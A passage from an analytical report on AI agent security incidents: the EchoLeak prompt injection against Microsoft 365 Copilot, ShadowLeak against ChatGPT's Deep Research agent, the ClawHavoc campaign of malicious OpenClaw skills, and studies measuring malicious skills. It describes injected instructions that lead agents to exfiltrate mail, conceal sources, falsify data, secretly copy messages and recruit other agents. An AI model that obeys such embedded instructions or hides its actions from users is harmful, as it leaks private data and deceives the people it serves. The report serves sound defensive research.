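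The flaw's entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, has two severity scores. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, or "high". Both used the same scoring system, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the components. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on 3.9 for how easy the flaw was to exploit but differed on its impact:

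NVD: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

The system applies the factor of 1.08, and a different impact formula, when an attack on one component harms something under separate security controls. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak did this, and the NVD judged that it did not. Microsoft also thought an attacker could alter some data. The disagreement over whether the attack crossed a security boundary alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, which is more than half of the gap. Neither score measures intent, so an identical flaw that a publisher had planted would get the same score.

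The evidence that nobody suffered harm is good but comes mostly from Microsoft. The company told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers. Its advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists "No" for whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Aim knew of no victims either, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed exploitation as "none" within days of publication, though it probably relied on what Microsoft and Aim had reported.

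Customers would have had trouble noticing an attack. The email could include an instruction to Copilot not to mention it as a source, and Reddy and Gujral note that the user might see only what looked like a broken image. The lack of reports from customers is therefore weak evidence that nobody was attacked. Microsoft was much better placed to check because it runs the service, but its advisory does not explain how it did so, and it is safer to conclude that there were no known victims than that there were none.

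### What the "vulnerable" label set in motion

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately and waited for the fix before publishing, a practice security researchers call coordinated disclosure. It gives the app's publisher time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it depends on the publisher being honest. With a malicious app, a private report would mainly give the culprit time to destroy evidence.

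The delay also left other companies without a public warning for about five months, even though Aim believed their agents could have similar weaknesses. Gruss said Aim hoped these companies would "wake up" once it published its findings.

Microsoft wrote the CVE record itself. The CVE programme authorises some companies to issue numbers for flaws in their own products, and Microsoft reserved the number for EchoLeak on April 9, two months before publishing the record. Cloud companies had long chosen not to disclose flaws that required no action from customers. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would publish records for critical cloud flaws even if customers did not need to act. It cited a new CVE rule that encourages a record if a flaw could cause significant harm or if somebody other than the supplier has to act. EchoLeak fell under the rule because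 it could cause significant harm.

Users were notified through the advisory, after the repair. An earlier warning might not have helped them much, because Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack. After the repair, customers could keep using Copilot, as they could with the honest but flawed email assistant.

### What European law now requires

In 2025, most of this depended on custom and company policy. Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products. The Act defines this as a flaw with reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission.

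A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and the authorities may do so if it fails to. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a customer's complaint or a news story can trigger the reporting deadlines.

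The Act would not have forced Microsoft to report EchoLeak. Its explanatory recitals, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), exempt flaws that researchers find in good faith. Microsoft could have reported the flaw voluntarily. If criminals had exploited it first and Microsoft had learned of the attack, the 24-hour deadline would have applied, assuming the Act covers Copilot.

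That last point is uncertain. The Act covers a manufacturer's cloud processing when a product needs it to perform one of its functions. Copilot inside an installed copy of Word may well be covered, but Copilot as a standalone online service may not. A separate directive covers cloud services sold as software.

Under these rules, the duty to report depends on the intent of whoever exploited the flaw, not the manufacturer's. The rules work for a company that wants to protect its users, but a publisher that steals data is unlikely to report itself within 24 hours. If an attacker inserts malicious code into a manufacturer's updates, the Act treats this as a "severe incident". The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the second notification.

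The reporting rules also do not require anyone to build a safer product. Most of the Act's other obligations, including its requirements for secure design, apply from December 11, 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The reporting duties already cover products that were on sale before that date.

### Whether the fault lies in the model

One could object that EchoLeak was not really Microsoft's flaw, because Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and any language model may follow instructions in the text it reads. Gruss called the mixing of trusted and untrusted data "the basic design flaw" of agents. If that is right, a CVE record for Copilot ties a weakness shared by all agents to one product.

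The model's weakness was necessary for the attack, but it was not sufficient. GPT-4 on its own has no access to a company's mailbox and no way to send data out of it. The comparison with the plain model, which the study of the 616 apps lacked, is easy here because the plain model could not have leaked the data at all. For any one malicious email, the probability of a leak is a product of three terms:

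P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(data gets out | followed)

The middle term depends mainly on the model, but also on the classifier and how Copilot assembles its prompt. Microsoft's software determines the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Copilot retrieves the email half the time, the model then follows its instruction 40% of the time, and the data always gets out when it does. The probability of a leak is 20%. Halving the model's likelihood of following the instruction would reduce this to 10%, while blocking every route out would reduce it to zero, whatever the model does.

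Willison makes a similar argument with what he calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A publisher chooses whether to combine all three. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text as untrusted, limiting what it can affect, and tightening the rules on loading content from other sites. These are mostly changes to the app, although marking text also depends on the model treating the marked text as untrusted.

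The objection does explain why such repairs tend not to last. If a publisher blocks one way of getting data out but the model still follows injected instructions, the next attacker only needs to find another. Gruss thought a lasting solution could come either from models that separate instructions from data or from mandatory controls in the apps. It is reasonable to say both that the whole industry has a weakness and that Copilot had a vulnerability.

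### Between accident and malice

A harder objection is that Microsoft knew about prompt injection when it sold Copilot, so the flaw was not a simple accident. Researchers had demonstrated attacks using text hidden in web pages in 2023, and Microsoft built a classifier to detect injected instructions, so it must have thought they could do harm. By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot, according to Reddy and Gujral.

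The law has grades of fault between accident and malice. Definitions vary between countries, but roughly, a negligent publisher fails to take reasonable care, whether or not it notices the risk. A reckless publisher knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Unlike a malicious publisher, neither intends the harm.

There is some case for negligence. Under a well-known American test, from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, a party has failed to take reasonable care when B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Extending the link filter to another standard way of writing links would probably have been a small burden, and the possible loss was large. But Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, which suggests that few attackers would have found the complete route by chance.

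It is harder to argue that Microsoft was reckless before January 2025. It knew about the general danger, but there is no sign that it knew about this route, and it had several defenses in place. Gruss said Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points but failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". Aim sells protection against such attacks and had no obvious reason to make Microsoft look careful.

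Microsoft's conduct over the following months is harder to defend, because it knew exactly what was wrong and kept Copilot running. Gruss called the repair time "on the (very) high side" and said Microsoft had to find and educate the right teams. Shutting Copilot down would have disrupted every customer to prevent an attack that few people knew about. Temporarily restricting its use of outside email might have been a better compromise. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's patches reportedly included options of this kind, although these leave out some relevant information. If Microsoft could have offered them in February, the delay looks careless, but it is hard to call Microsoft indifferent when it was trying to repair the flaw in April.

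Even a reckless publisher, unlike a malicious one, would rather its users came to no harm and has no reason to sabotage the patch. This difference matters for the remedy, but customers may still decide to leave a publisher that repeatedly takes serious risks with their data. Recklessness is often easier for them to judge than malice, because the dates of reports and repairs help show what the publisher knew and how long it waited.

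### Similar flaws since EchoLeak

Researchers have continued to find such flaws in leading assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for private data and send it to an outside address. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in every repeated test. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the attack.

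Copilot has had several other flaws. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another command-injection flaw with the same score of 9.3 and no known exploitation, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). Microsoft's 2026 advisory, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, covers a further flaw that required no action from customers.

In June 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack on Copilot that worked after a user clicked one link. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and that nobody had reported real attacks. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to the image service of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which suggests that the data left through a site Copilot trusted. Bing was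 already on Copilot's list of approved image sources when Aim published its report in 2025. If the route was similar, Microsoft had known for at least a year that an approved site could pass data to an attacker. That would make a stronger case for negligence than EchoLeak did, but it still wouldn't show that Microsoft wanted data stolen.

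## The ClawHub campaign of 2026: apps built to steal

In late January 2026, attackers began filling ClawHub with skills that installed password-stealing malware. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The security company Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. The attackers published the skills themselves, and anyone who followed the setup instructions installed the malware. Unlike EchoLeak, the campaign did not need a flaw in a legitimate product.

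### A useful skill with a fake prerequisite

The attackers typically advertised a skill as a way to summarise YouTube videos, track a cryptocurrency wallet or fetch share prices. Its documentation looked professional, but under "Prerequisites" it listed another program to install first, and that program was the malware.

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that Windows users then downloaded a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners cannot inspect. The archive contained a trojan (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) that could record keystrokes. Mac users copied a disguised command from a text-sharing site. The command downloaded a program that Koi identified as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, documents and the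 contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The skill packages contained almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) concludes that "the malware is the workflow". No antivirus engine flagged the package for one skill, "Yahoo Finance", but several flagged the program that Windows users had to download, and 16 flagged the Mac one.

An agent may also carry out the instruction itself. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of malicious skills, compares the fake prerequisite to a phishing email that tells an employee to install an urgent update, with the agent in the employee's place.

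### How many skills, and how many publishers

Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov worked with his own OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to ClawHavoc because their tactics were nearly identical. By February 16, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had found 824 malicious ones (about 8%).

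The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two prediction-market tools had hundreds of lines of working code and one hidden line that gave an attacker control of the computer. A weather tool sent the agent's file of secret keys to an outside address. The other three required a fake program called "AuthTool". Koi lists these three as a separate campaign, but the Mac version of their malware came from the same server address as ClawHavoc's. Koi seems to have divided the skills by technique, so the same people may have been behind all 338.

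VirusTotal linked 314 skills to a single ClawHub account, "hightower6eu", and identified every one as malicious. The account's "Yahoo Finance" skill led to the same two malware files that Koi found, judging by the digital fingerprints both companies published. The account was therefore probably responsible for much of ClawHavoc.

Guo and colleagues later collected 703 malicious skills that people had published, and two researchers confirmed each one by reading its code and text. In 607 of them (86%), the attack relied on a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703, and the other 48 averaged fewer than three each. The 86% is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers favour the method, because those two accounts could be responsible for most of it.

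It is also not an estimate for ClawHub as a whole, because Guo and colleagues started from skills that security companies had already exposed, then looked for others by the same accounts or on similar topics. This method could easily miss an attacker who published one unusual skill.

Other counts vary widely. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports malicious behaviour in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from several marketplaces, or about 2%. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count from the security company Acronis. These figures come from different samples and probably reflect different standards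 of proof, so they don't form a trend.

### Why the evidence points to intent

The evidence of malicious intent behind ClawHavoc comes from the skills and the malware, since no confession from the people responsible has been published. It is still much stronger than the evidence against the 616 chatbots in the app store study.

The payload is the best evidence that these skills were built to steal. A tool that summarises videos has no use for its user's saved passwords or cryptocurrency. Requiring a helper program is weak evidence by itself, because many legitimate skills need one, but an honest publisher would hardly ever choose a password stealer as the helper.

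The 314 skills from one account covered finance, social media, software updates and other unrelated subjects, but they followed a similar pattern of sending users to untrusted outside code. This repetition makes it hard to believe that an honest publisher linked to a real helper program and an intruder later replaced it with malware. An honest publisher might copy a bad template many times, but would still need a reason for so many different tools to depend on an outside download.

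The "hightower6eu" account could also have been stolen from an honest publisher, though there is no sign of this. A stolen account would normally include some honest apps, which are what make it worth stealing, but VirusTotal found no harmless skills among those it analysed from this account. The person behind it remains unknown and may not have written the malware, since Atomic Stealer can be rented.

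The names also suggest deception, some more strongly than others. Koi counted 29 skills with names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", which would catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's command-line tool. It is hard to think of an honest reason to publish so many of these. Names such as "yahoo-finance" and "google-workspace" are weaker evidence, because an honest developer might also name a skill after the service it connects to. However, ClawHavoc included about two dozen versions of "yahoo-finance" that differed only in a few random characters at the end of the name. An honest developer would normally update one skill instead of publishing spare copies, which help an attacker who expects some to be removed.

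The skills share infrastructure. Bitdefender found the same server address that Koi did, hosting both scripts and malware. The shared address is good evidence of a common operation but weaker evidence of a single attacker. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 40 skills that sent users to one malicious website. One account published 37 of them and another published the other three. The second account could belong to the same attacker, or two attackers could be renting the same service.

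Some of these signs are not independent, since someone who publishes hundreds of copies is likely to reuse a server. Even allowing for this, an honest mistake is unlikely.

### Careless skills and odd ones

VirusTotal used a language model to summarise what each of 3,016 OpenClaw skills would do, and divided the dangerous ones into those that were intentionally malicious and those that had poor security. The flaws in the second group included secrets such as passwords or access keys left in the code, more permissions than the task needed, unsafe ways of running commands, and careless handling of user input. VirusTotal partly blames "vibe coding", in which people quickly generate software with AI and publish it without much thought about security.

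The carelessly written skills are vulnerable apps. A password left in the code may mainly endanger the publisher, while unsafe command handling could let a stranger take over a user's computer.

VirusTotal gives no total for malicious or careless skills, only "hundreds" with malicious characteristics. The 314 from one account set a minimum for the malicious group, but there is no similar basis for estimating the number of careless skills.

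Some skills fit neither group. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes "devinism", a skill billed as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer adds text to files that OpenClaw loads in every session, so the text can keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the skill. Another skill, "wake-up", instructs agents to recruit other agents and contact a server every four hours for new instructions. VirusTotal thought "wake-up" looked like an art project or a social experiment.

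Both publishers intended these effects, so neither skill is a careless mistake. The publishers were also fairly open about the effects, so a search for undocumented behaviour might miss both skills. There is no sign that either publisher was stealing anything. A registry can still reasonably remove such skills, because whoever controls the server behind "wake-up" could later send harmful instructions with little warning to users.

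A third skill, "evilweather", fetched a weather report and then tried to add its publisher's login key to the user's machine. VirusTotal calls this a proof of concept but says that "the intent is unambiguous". The intent to gain access is clear enough, but it is harder to tell whether the publisher planned to use that access or only to show that the trick worked, since the code would be the same. The difference hardly matters to users, because a stranger may be able to log in either way.

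### Removal, bans and a middle verdict

Koi gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills for removal. According to Secure Blink's *OpenClaw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills in major supply chain attack*, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills on February 2 or 3, within about a week of the first uploads. Unlike Aim, which had waited for Microsoft to make a fix, nobody waited for the publishers to fix their skills.

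ClawHub then built automatic checks. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) lists four: a search for known dangerous patterns in code, a search for signs of prompt injection, an assessment by a language model, and a VirusTotal scan. Tencent considers these effective against attacks like ClawHavoc, which put the malicious command directly in the documentation.

Under the arrangement OpenClaw announced with VirusTotal in February, ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, blocks downloads of those judged malicious, and keeps those judged suspicious available with a warning.

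The warning is a sensible compromise for a careless skill, which users may still want while the publisher fixes it. However, the "suspicious" label reflects the scanner's confidence and doesn't identify the kind of problem. A skill from an honest publisher who asked for too many permissions can receive the same warning as a skill built to steal that the scanner flagged with low confidence, so users cannot tell whether to wait for a patch or stay away.

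A registry would struggle without the middle category, because the scanners that catch the most malicious skills also flag many benign ones. Guo and colleagues tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated and confirmed in a sandbox, and on 4,000 popular skills they treated as benign. The best overall performer, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 (23.4%) of the benign ones.

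Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 2% are malicious. At those rates, the scanner would flag 197 of the 200 malicious skills and about 2,296 of the 9,800 honest ones. The probability that a flagged skill is malicious would be:

197 / (197 + 2,296) ≈ 8%

Blocking every flagged skill would therefore penalize about twelve honest publishers for each malicious one. Guo and colleagues attribute the false alarms to honest skills that install helpers, run commands or ask for access keys, as malicious skills do. A scanner has to determine whether the advertised task justifies the action, and current scanners often get this wrong.

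VirusTotal had the opposite weakness in the same test. It caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills, though it flagged just 4 of the 4,000 benign ones. The test may understate its false alarms, because the benign skills had all passed ClawHub's own screening, which includes VirusTotal.

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attackers. Most of these skills delivered malware in the ClawHavoc style, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 skills that stole credentials directly. A registry that relied on this check alone would stop another campaign like ClawHavoc but miss many skills that steal credentials with a short custom script, as the weather tool did.

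Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed the ClawHub registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that had got past ClawHub's checks. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved after Unit 42 reported them. A ban does little to stop an attacker if opening another account is easy.

### VirusTotal's figures from October 2026

In the most recent large count, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) classifies 6,637 of the 35,878 agent skills submitted to VirusTotal, or 18.5%, as malicious. People may be more likely to submit a skill they already distrust, so this is not the share of malicious skills in any registry.

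Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. A typical ClawHavoc skill could fall into the same category, because it also consisted mostly of written instructions and kept its malware elsewhere. The 62% figure is therefore not necessarily evidence that attackers have changed their methods since February.

A careful reader of the raw files could have seen the harmful part of most of the malicious skills. VirusTotal found deliberate hiding in 90 of them (1.4%). Of these, 56 placed the harmful instruction after a long run of blank lines, 28 put it in a comment that agents read but web pages do not display, and six used invisible characters. VirusTotal regards these numbers as minimums.

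One of these skills retrieved health statistics but contained an instruction, placed after 733 blank lines, to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero whatever the data showed. Another helped users write sales emails and secretly copied each message to an outside address. The health skill stole nothing, which suggests that a definition of malice based on theft would be too narrow.

A hidden instruction is deliberate, but not necessarily meant to harm. One of the six skills with invisible text lists Snyk Labs, part of a security company, as its author. Its hidden instruction only opens the computer's calculator, a traditional way for researchers to demonstrate an attack. Another website had redistributed the skill, and VirusTotal included it among the 6,637. The total therefore includes at least a few demonstrations, though probably too few to change the overall picture.

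### Records of malware and records of flaws

A vulnerability record, such as EchoLeak's CVE entry, typically identifies a product, the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and any fix. Most of this is useless for a ClawHavoc skill, which has no safe version. A score for how easily an outsider could exploit the skill would also be irrelevant, because the attacker is the skill's publisher.

Records of malicious packages mainly help people recognise the package and anything related to it. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* assigns the skills to a new malware family, Trojan/OpenClaw.PolySkill, the first entry with an OpenClaw prefix in the security company's naming database. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, along with fingerprints of the malware and the server addresses it used. A company can search its computers for these. If it finds a match, it should delete the skill and replace any passwords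 and keys the malware could have reached, because deleting the skill does not recover anything already stolen.

These identifiers go out of date quickly. A small change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, and an attacker can publish the same skill under another name. Defenders therefore have to keep adding to a malware record as new copies appear, whereas a CVE number stays attached to the same flaw.

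Some databases also preserve the malicious code. Guo and colleagues generated realistic test cases using a collection of 3,026 confirmed malicious packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python software. The collection includes the packages' source code and notes on how each attack worked. Such copies are valuable because registries often delete malicious skills soon after someone exposes them. Guo and colleagues had to recover some deleted skills from the edit history of public code repositories, then check that they had the version in the original report and not a later, cleaned-up one.

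Keeping public copies of malicious skills can put users at risk. OpenSourceMalware could still find all 40 skills from the malicious-website group in OpenClaw's public code repository, and called the repository "part of the problem". Deleting them everywhere would protect users better, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the publishers deserved to be called malicious. Guo and colleagues make a similar complaint about security companies that publish counts of malicious skills but withhold the samples.

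## The 157 skills: proving intent from behaviour

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 agent skills from two public registries and judged 157 of them malicious. They set out to exclude careless publishers and, unlike the researchers who counted 616 dangerous chatbots, ran each suspicious skill in a sandbox to see what it did before labelling it. Their evidence is convincing for some of the 157 skills but not all. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same set in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and confirmed 95.

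The 157 malicious skills make up 0.16% of the skills collected in January 2026. A few weeks later, Koi's audit of ClawHub put the malicious share at 12%, but a malware campaign was then under way on ClawHub.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

The skills came from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which find skills by crawling public code repositories and do not vet them. Liu and colleagues began with static analysis, which examines files without running them. They defined 14 warning patterns, such as code that reads access keys, code that sends data to an outside address, and instructions for an agent to override its user. They ran a text search on the scripts and also used a language model to check the written instructions. At least one pattern appeared in 4,287 skills.

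The researchers then ran all 4,287 skills in isolated containers, three to five times each, with a limit of 60 seconds. Every container held fake access keys and login keys as decoys. A skill raised a runtime alarm if it sent a decoy to an outside address, contacted a domain its documentation did not mention, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights. Where a decoy is sent matters as much as whether it is sent, because a legitimate skill could trigger the first alarm by picking up a fake key and using it to log in to its own service.

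Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that raised an alarm. They read the logs and code, compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation, and rated their confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers gave it at least a 2.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of previous stage | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
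| Collected | 98,380 | | 100% |
| Flagged by static analysis | 4,287 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Raised a runtime alarm | 762 | 17.8% | 0.77% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 20.6% | 0.16% |

Liu and colleagues report that the reviewers agreed on 94.5% of skills, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

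A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The published agreement rate and kappa are hard to reconcile with a review of 762 skills. If each reviewer called about 157 of them malicious, chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, and kappa would be (0.945 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673), or about 0.83. The reviewers would also have disagreed on about 42 skills, whereas Liu and colleagues mention resolving nine disagreements. Perhaps they calculated agreement on a smaller, more balanced set.

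A kappa of 0.83 would still be high, so the discrepancy matters less than the fact that the two reviewers had also defined the 14 warning patterns. Their agreement shows that they applied a shared standard consistently, but they could still both have mistaken carelessness for malice.

### A definition in two halves

Liu and colleagues call a skill malicious if it shows at least one of six harmful behaviours and its implementation indicates "intentional abuse rather than an incidental bug". The six behaviours are stealing credentials, sending out sensitive data, running code from outside, abusing privileges, manipulating the agent, and hiding functions from the user.

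The second condition separates a malicious skill from a vulnerable one, but the reviewers had no checklist for it and had to judge it case by case. Their confidence ratings reflected the strength of the behavioural evidence, which is not quite the same as evidence of purpose.

Some cases leave little doubt about intent. A skill called "math-calculator" contained a reverse shell, a connection that gives someone elsewhere control of the computer. A calculator doesn't need a reverse shell, and developers don't write one by accident.

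Other cases may have innocent explanations. One email skill instructed the agent to blind-copy a particular address without asking permission or telling the user. This is a serious breach of privacy for a stranger who installs the skill. But the registries index public repositories automatically, and some publishers may have written skills for their own use. Someone who wants a copy of their own mail might well write those instructions to stop the agent from asking about it each time.

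The same explanation could fit a skill called "Lark Agent", which came with login details for its publisher's workspace. Liu and colleagues treat this as a way to connect victims to an attacker's workspace, but the developer may have forgotten to remove a private settings file.

A third skill, "Full Upload Injected PPTX", copied a legitimate presentation tool almost exactly but added three lines of instructions for the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The addition was clearly deliberate, but the skill may have been a security researcher's demonstration, since malware doesn't usually describe the attack in its name.

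Liu and colleagues assume in their threat model that the publisher distributes the skill for unsuspecting people to install. If a crawler found the skill, that assumption also needs evidence, such as a misleading description written for strangers or an attempt to promote the skill.

### What a static alarm is worth

Of the 4,287 skills that static analysis flagged, Liu and colleagues confirmed 157:

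157 / 4,287 ≈ 3.7%

A registry that deleted every flagged skill would remove about 26 unconfirmed skills for each confirmed one. A flag multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 24, assuming the first stage missed no malicious skills, but those odds start so low that a flagged skill is still unlikely to be malicious. A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect a skill or delay installing it, but a poor reason to ban its publisher.

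*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study by another group, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It examined 2,887 pairs, each made up of a skill that two scanners had both flagged and the skill's code repository. A language model checked whether each skill fitted the surrounding project, and only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also manually inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and considered all of them benign.

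This check can miss a harmful skill that an attacker puts in a respectable-looking project. The altered presentation tool might pass, since nearly all of its text came from a legitimate skill. The 0.52% is probably too low an estimate of malice, but it supports the view that most alarms have ordinary explanations.

The scanners' results also differ. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. If every skill flagged by any scanner is counted as malicious, the total grows with the number of scanners.

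### The earlier figure of 26.1%

A month before this collection, Liu and several of the same researchers had published a study of skills from the same two registries. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flagged a much more alarming number, 8,126 of 31,132 skills (26.1%), as containing at least one "vulnerability".

They used that word for three things that their method could not reliably separate: code meant to harm, insecure code written through negligence, and patterns that might enable harm whatever the publisher intended. The largest group, 3,985 skills (12.8%), had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying an exact version of an outside component. Another 2,522 (8.1%) had patterns that could indicate negligence or an attack. The remaining 1,619 (5.2%) had high-severity patterns, which the researchers said strongly suggested malicious intent.

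That last inference was too strong. The researchers had assigned each pattern a severity in advance, and they automatically rated a skill "likely malicious" if it contained a pattern from the top tier. These patterns included collecting access keys from a computer's settings, and downloading and running a script. Legitimate software often does both. Yang and colleagues give the example of SDKMAN, a developer tool whose official installation command downloads and runs a script.

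The researchers found that the top tier was a weak guide to intent. They manually reviewed the 87 skills they considered most dangerous and found clear signs of malice in 23 (26.4%). The rest could have been malicious or could have had an innocent explanation, such as a legitimate backup tool sending files to the wrong place.

The 26.1% and the 0.16% are therefore compatible. The 26.1% estimates how many skills deserve a closer look, mostly for poor security, while the 0.16% is the share that two reviewers believed were built to do harm. But the earlier 5.2% was supposed to indicate malice, and it is about 32 times the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed in January. Their tests in the second study were much stricter and would have missed some malicious skills, but much of the gap probably comes from non-malicious skills that had matched a suspicious pattern.

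### Security tools as false alarms

After the runtime tests, the reviewers dismissed 605 of the 762 flagged skills. Most were benign tools that perform sensitive actions, such as penetration-testing utilities, credential managers and software diagnostic tools. A smaller number contained dormant or unfinished code that did nothing harmful during the tests.

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission. Their tools scan networks, search for exposed passwords and try to gain higher privileges, much as an intruder would. In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues called such tools "dangerous by design". Their scanner flagged 67.4% of the 89 skills in the security category, the highest rate of any category.

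The researchers reviewed the 60 flagged security skills and judged that 68.3% behaved as legitimate tools. The other 19 had worrying signs such as hidden data transfers or deceptive descriptions. The review cut the rate for the category from 67.4% to 21.4%. Labelling all 60 malicious would have been unfair to most of their publishers. But if the researchers had exempted the whole category, attackers could easily have disguised malicious skills as security tools.

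How researchers treat offensive security tools can considerably change how many malicious skills a study reports. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned about 134,000 skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. It excluded offensive security tools unless they attacked the person who installed them or that person's agent. Counting the excluded tools would have raised the total to 211.

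This rule is sensible for protecting users because it depends on who suffers the harm, but it does not cover publishers who intend to harm only people other than users.

### Undocumented behaviour as evidence of intent

Liu and colleagues' main evidence for intent is undocumented behaviour, which they call "shadow features". Two reviewers compared what each skill did with its public description and recorded a feature only if both thought a reader could not have inferred it from that description. They found such features in 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%), with an inter-rater kappa of 0.83.

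Of the undocumented features, 47.2% were connections to unmentioned network addresses, 18.4% were actions that happened only under certain conditions, 11.0% were disguised code, and 6.7% were instructions in comments or other hidden text. The rest included silent changes to files and covert logging.

These features differ in how much they reveal about the publisher. Disguising code and hiding instructions take effort that an honest publisher seldom has a reason to make. An unmentioned network address could result from a short or outdated description. Liu and colleagues argue that benign developers "have no reason to hide functionality", but a developer can leave something out without trying to hide it.

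Judging how meaningful the 73.2% is requires the same figure for careless skills, which Liu and colleagues do not provide. They could have applied the test to a sample of the 605 dismissed skills.

Other research suggests that innocent mismatches are common. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) attributes 81.1% of the mismatches it classified to gaps in documentation, though nobody validated those automated labels of intent. Yang and colleagues examined 345 cases in which a scanner had wrongly flagged a benign skill for not matching its stated scope. In 43% of them, the mismatch was real, for example because the skill overstated what it could do or had more permissions than it needed.

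The 73.2% is also partly circular, because skills with undocumented behaviour were more likely to enter the malicious group. Hidden functionality was one of the six behaviours that could make a skill count as malicious, contacting an undocumented domain set off a runtime alarm, and the reviewers compared behaviour with documentation before they reached a verdict.

Another result is completely circular. Liu and colleagues divided the 157 skills into three levels of sophistication and found undocumented behaviour in 0% of the basic skills, 86.1% of the intermediate ones and 100% of the advanced ones. They conclude that concealment increases with sophistication, but the 0% and the 100% follow from their definitions, which exclude undocumented behaviour from basic skills and require it in advanced ones.

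### Several harmful techniques in one skill

Liu and colleagues also argue that a skill with many harmful features is unlikely to have them by accident. They recorded 632 "vulnerabilities" in the 157 skills, an average of 4.03 each, and 80.3% of the skills had at least three.

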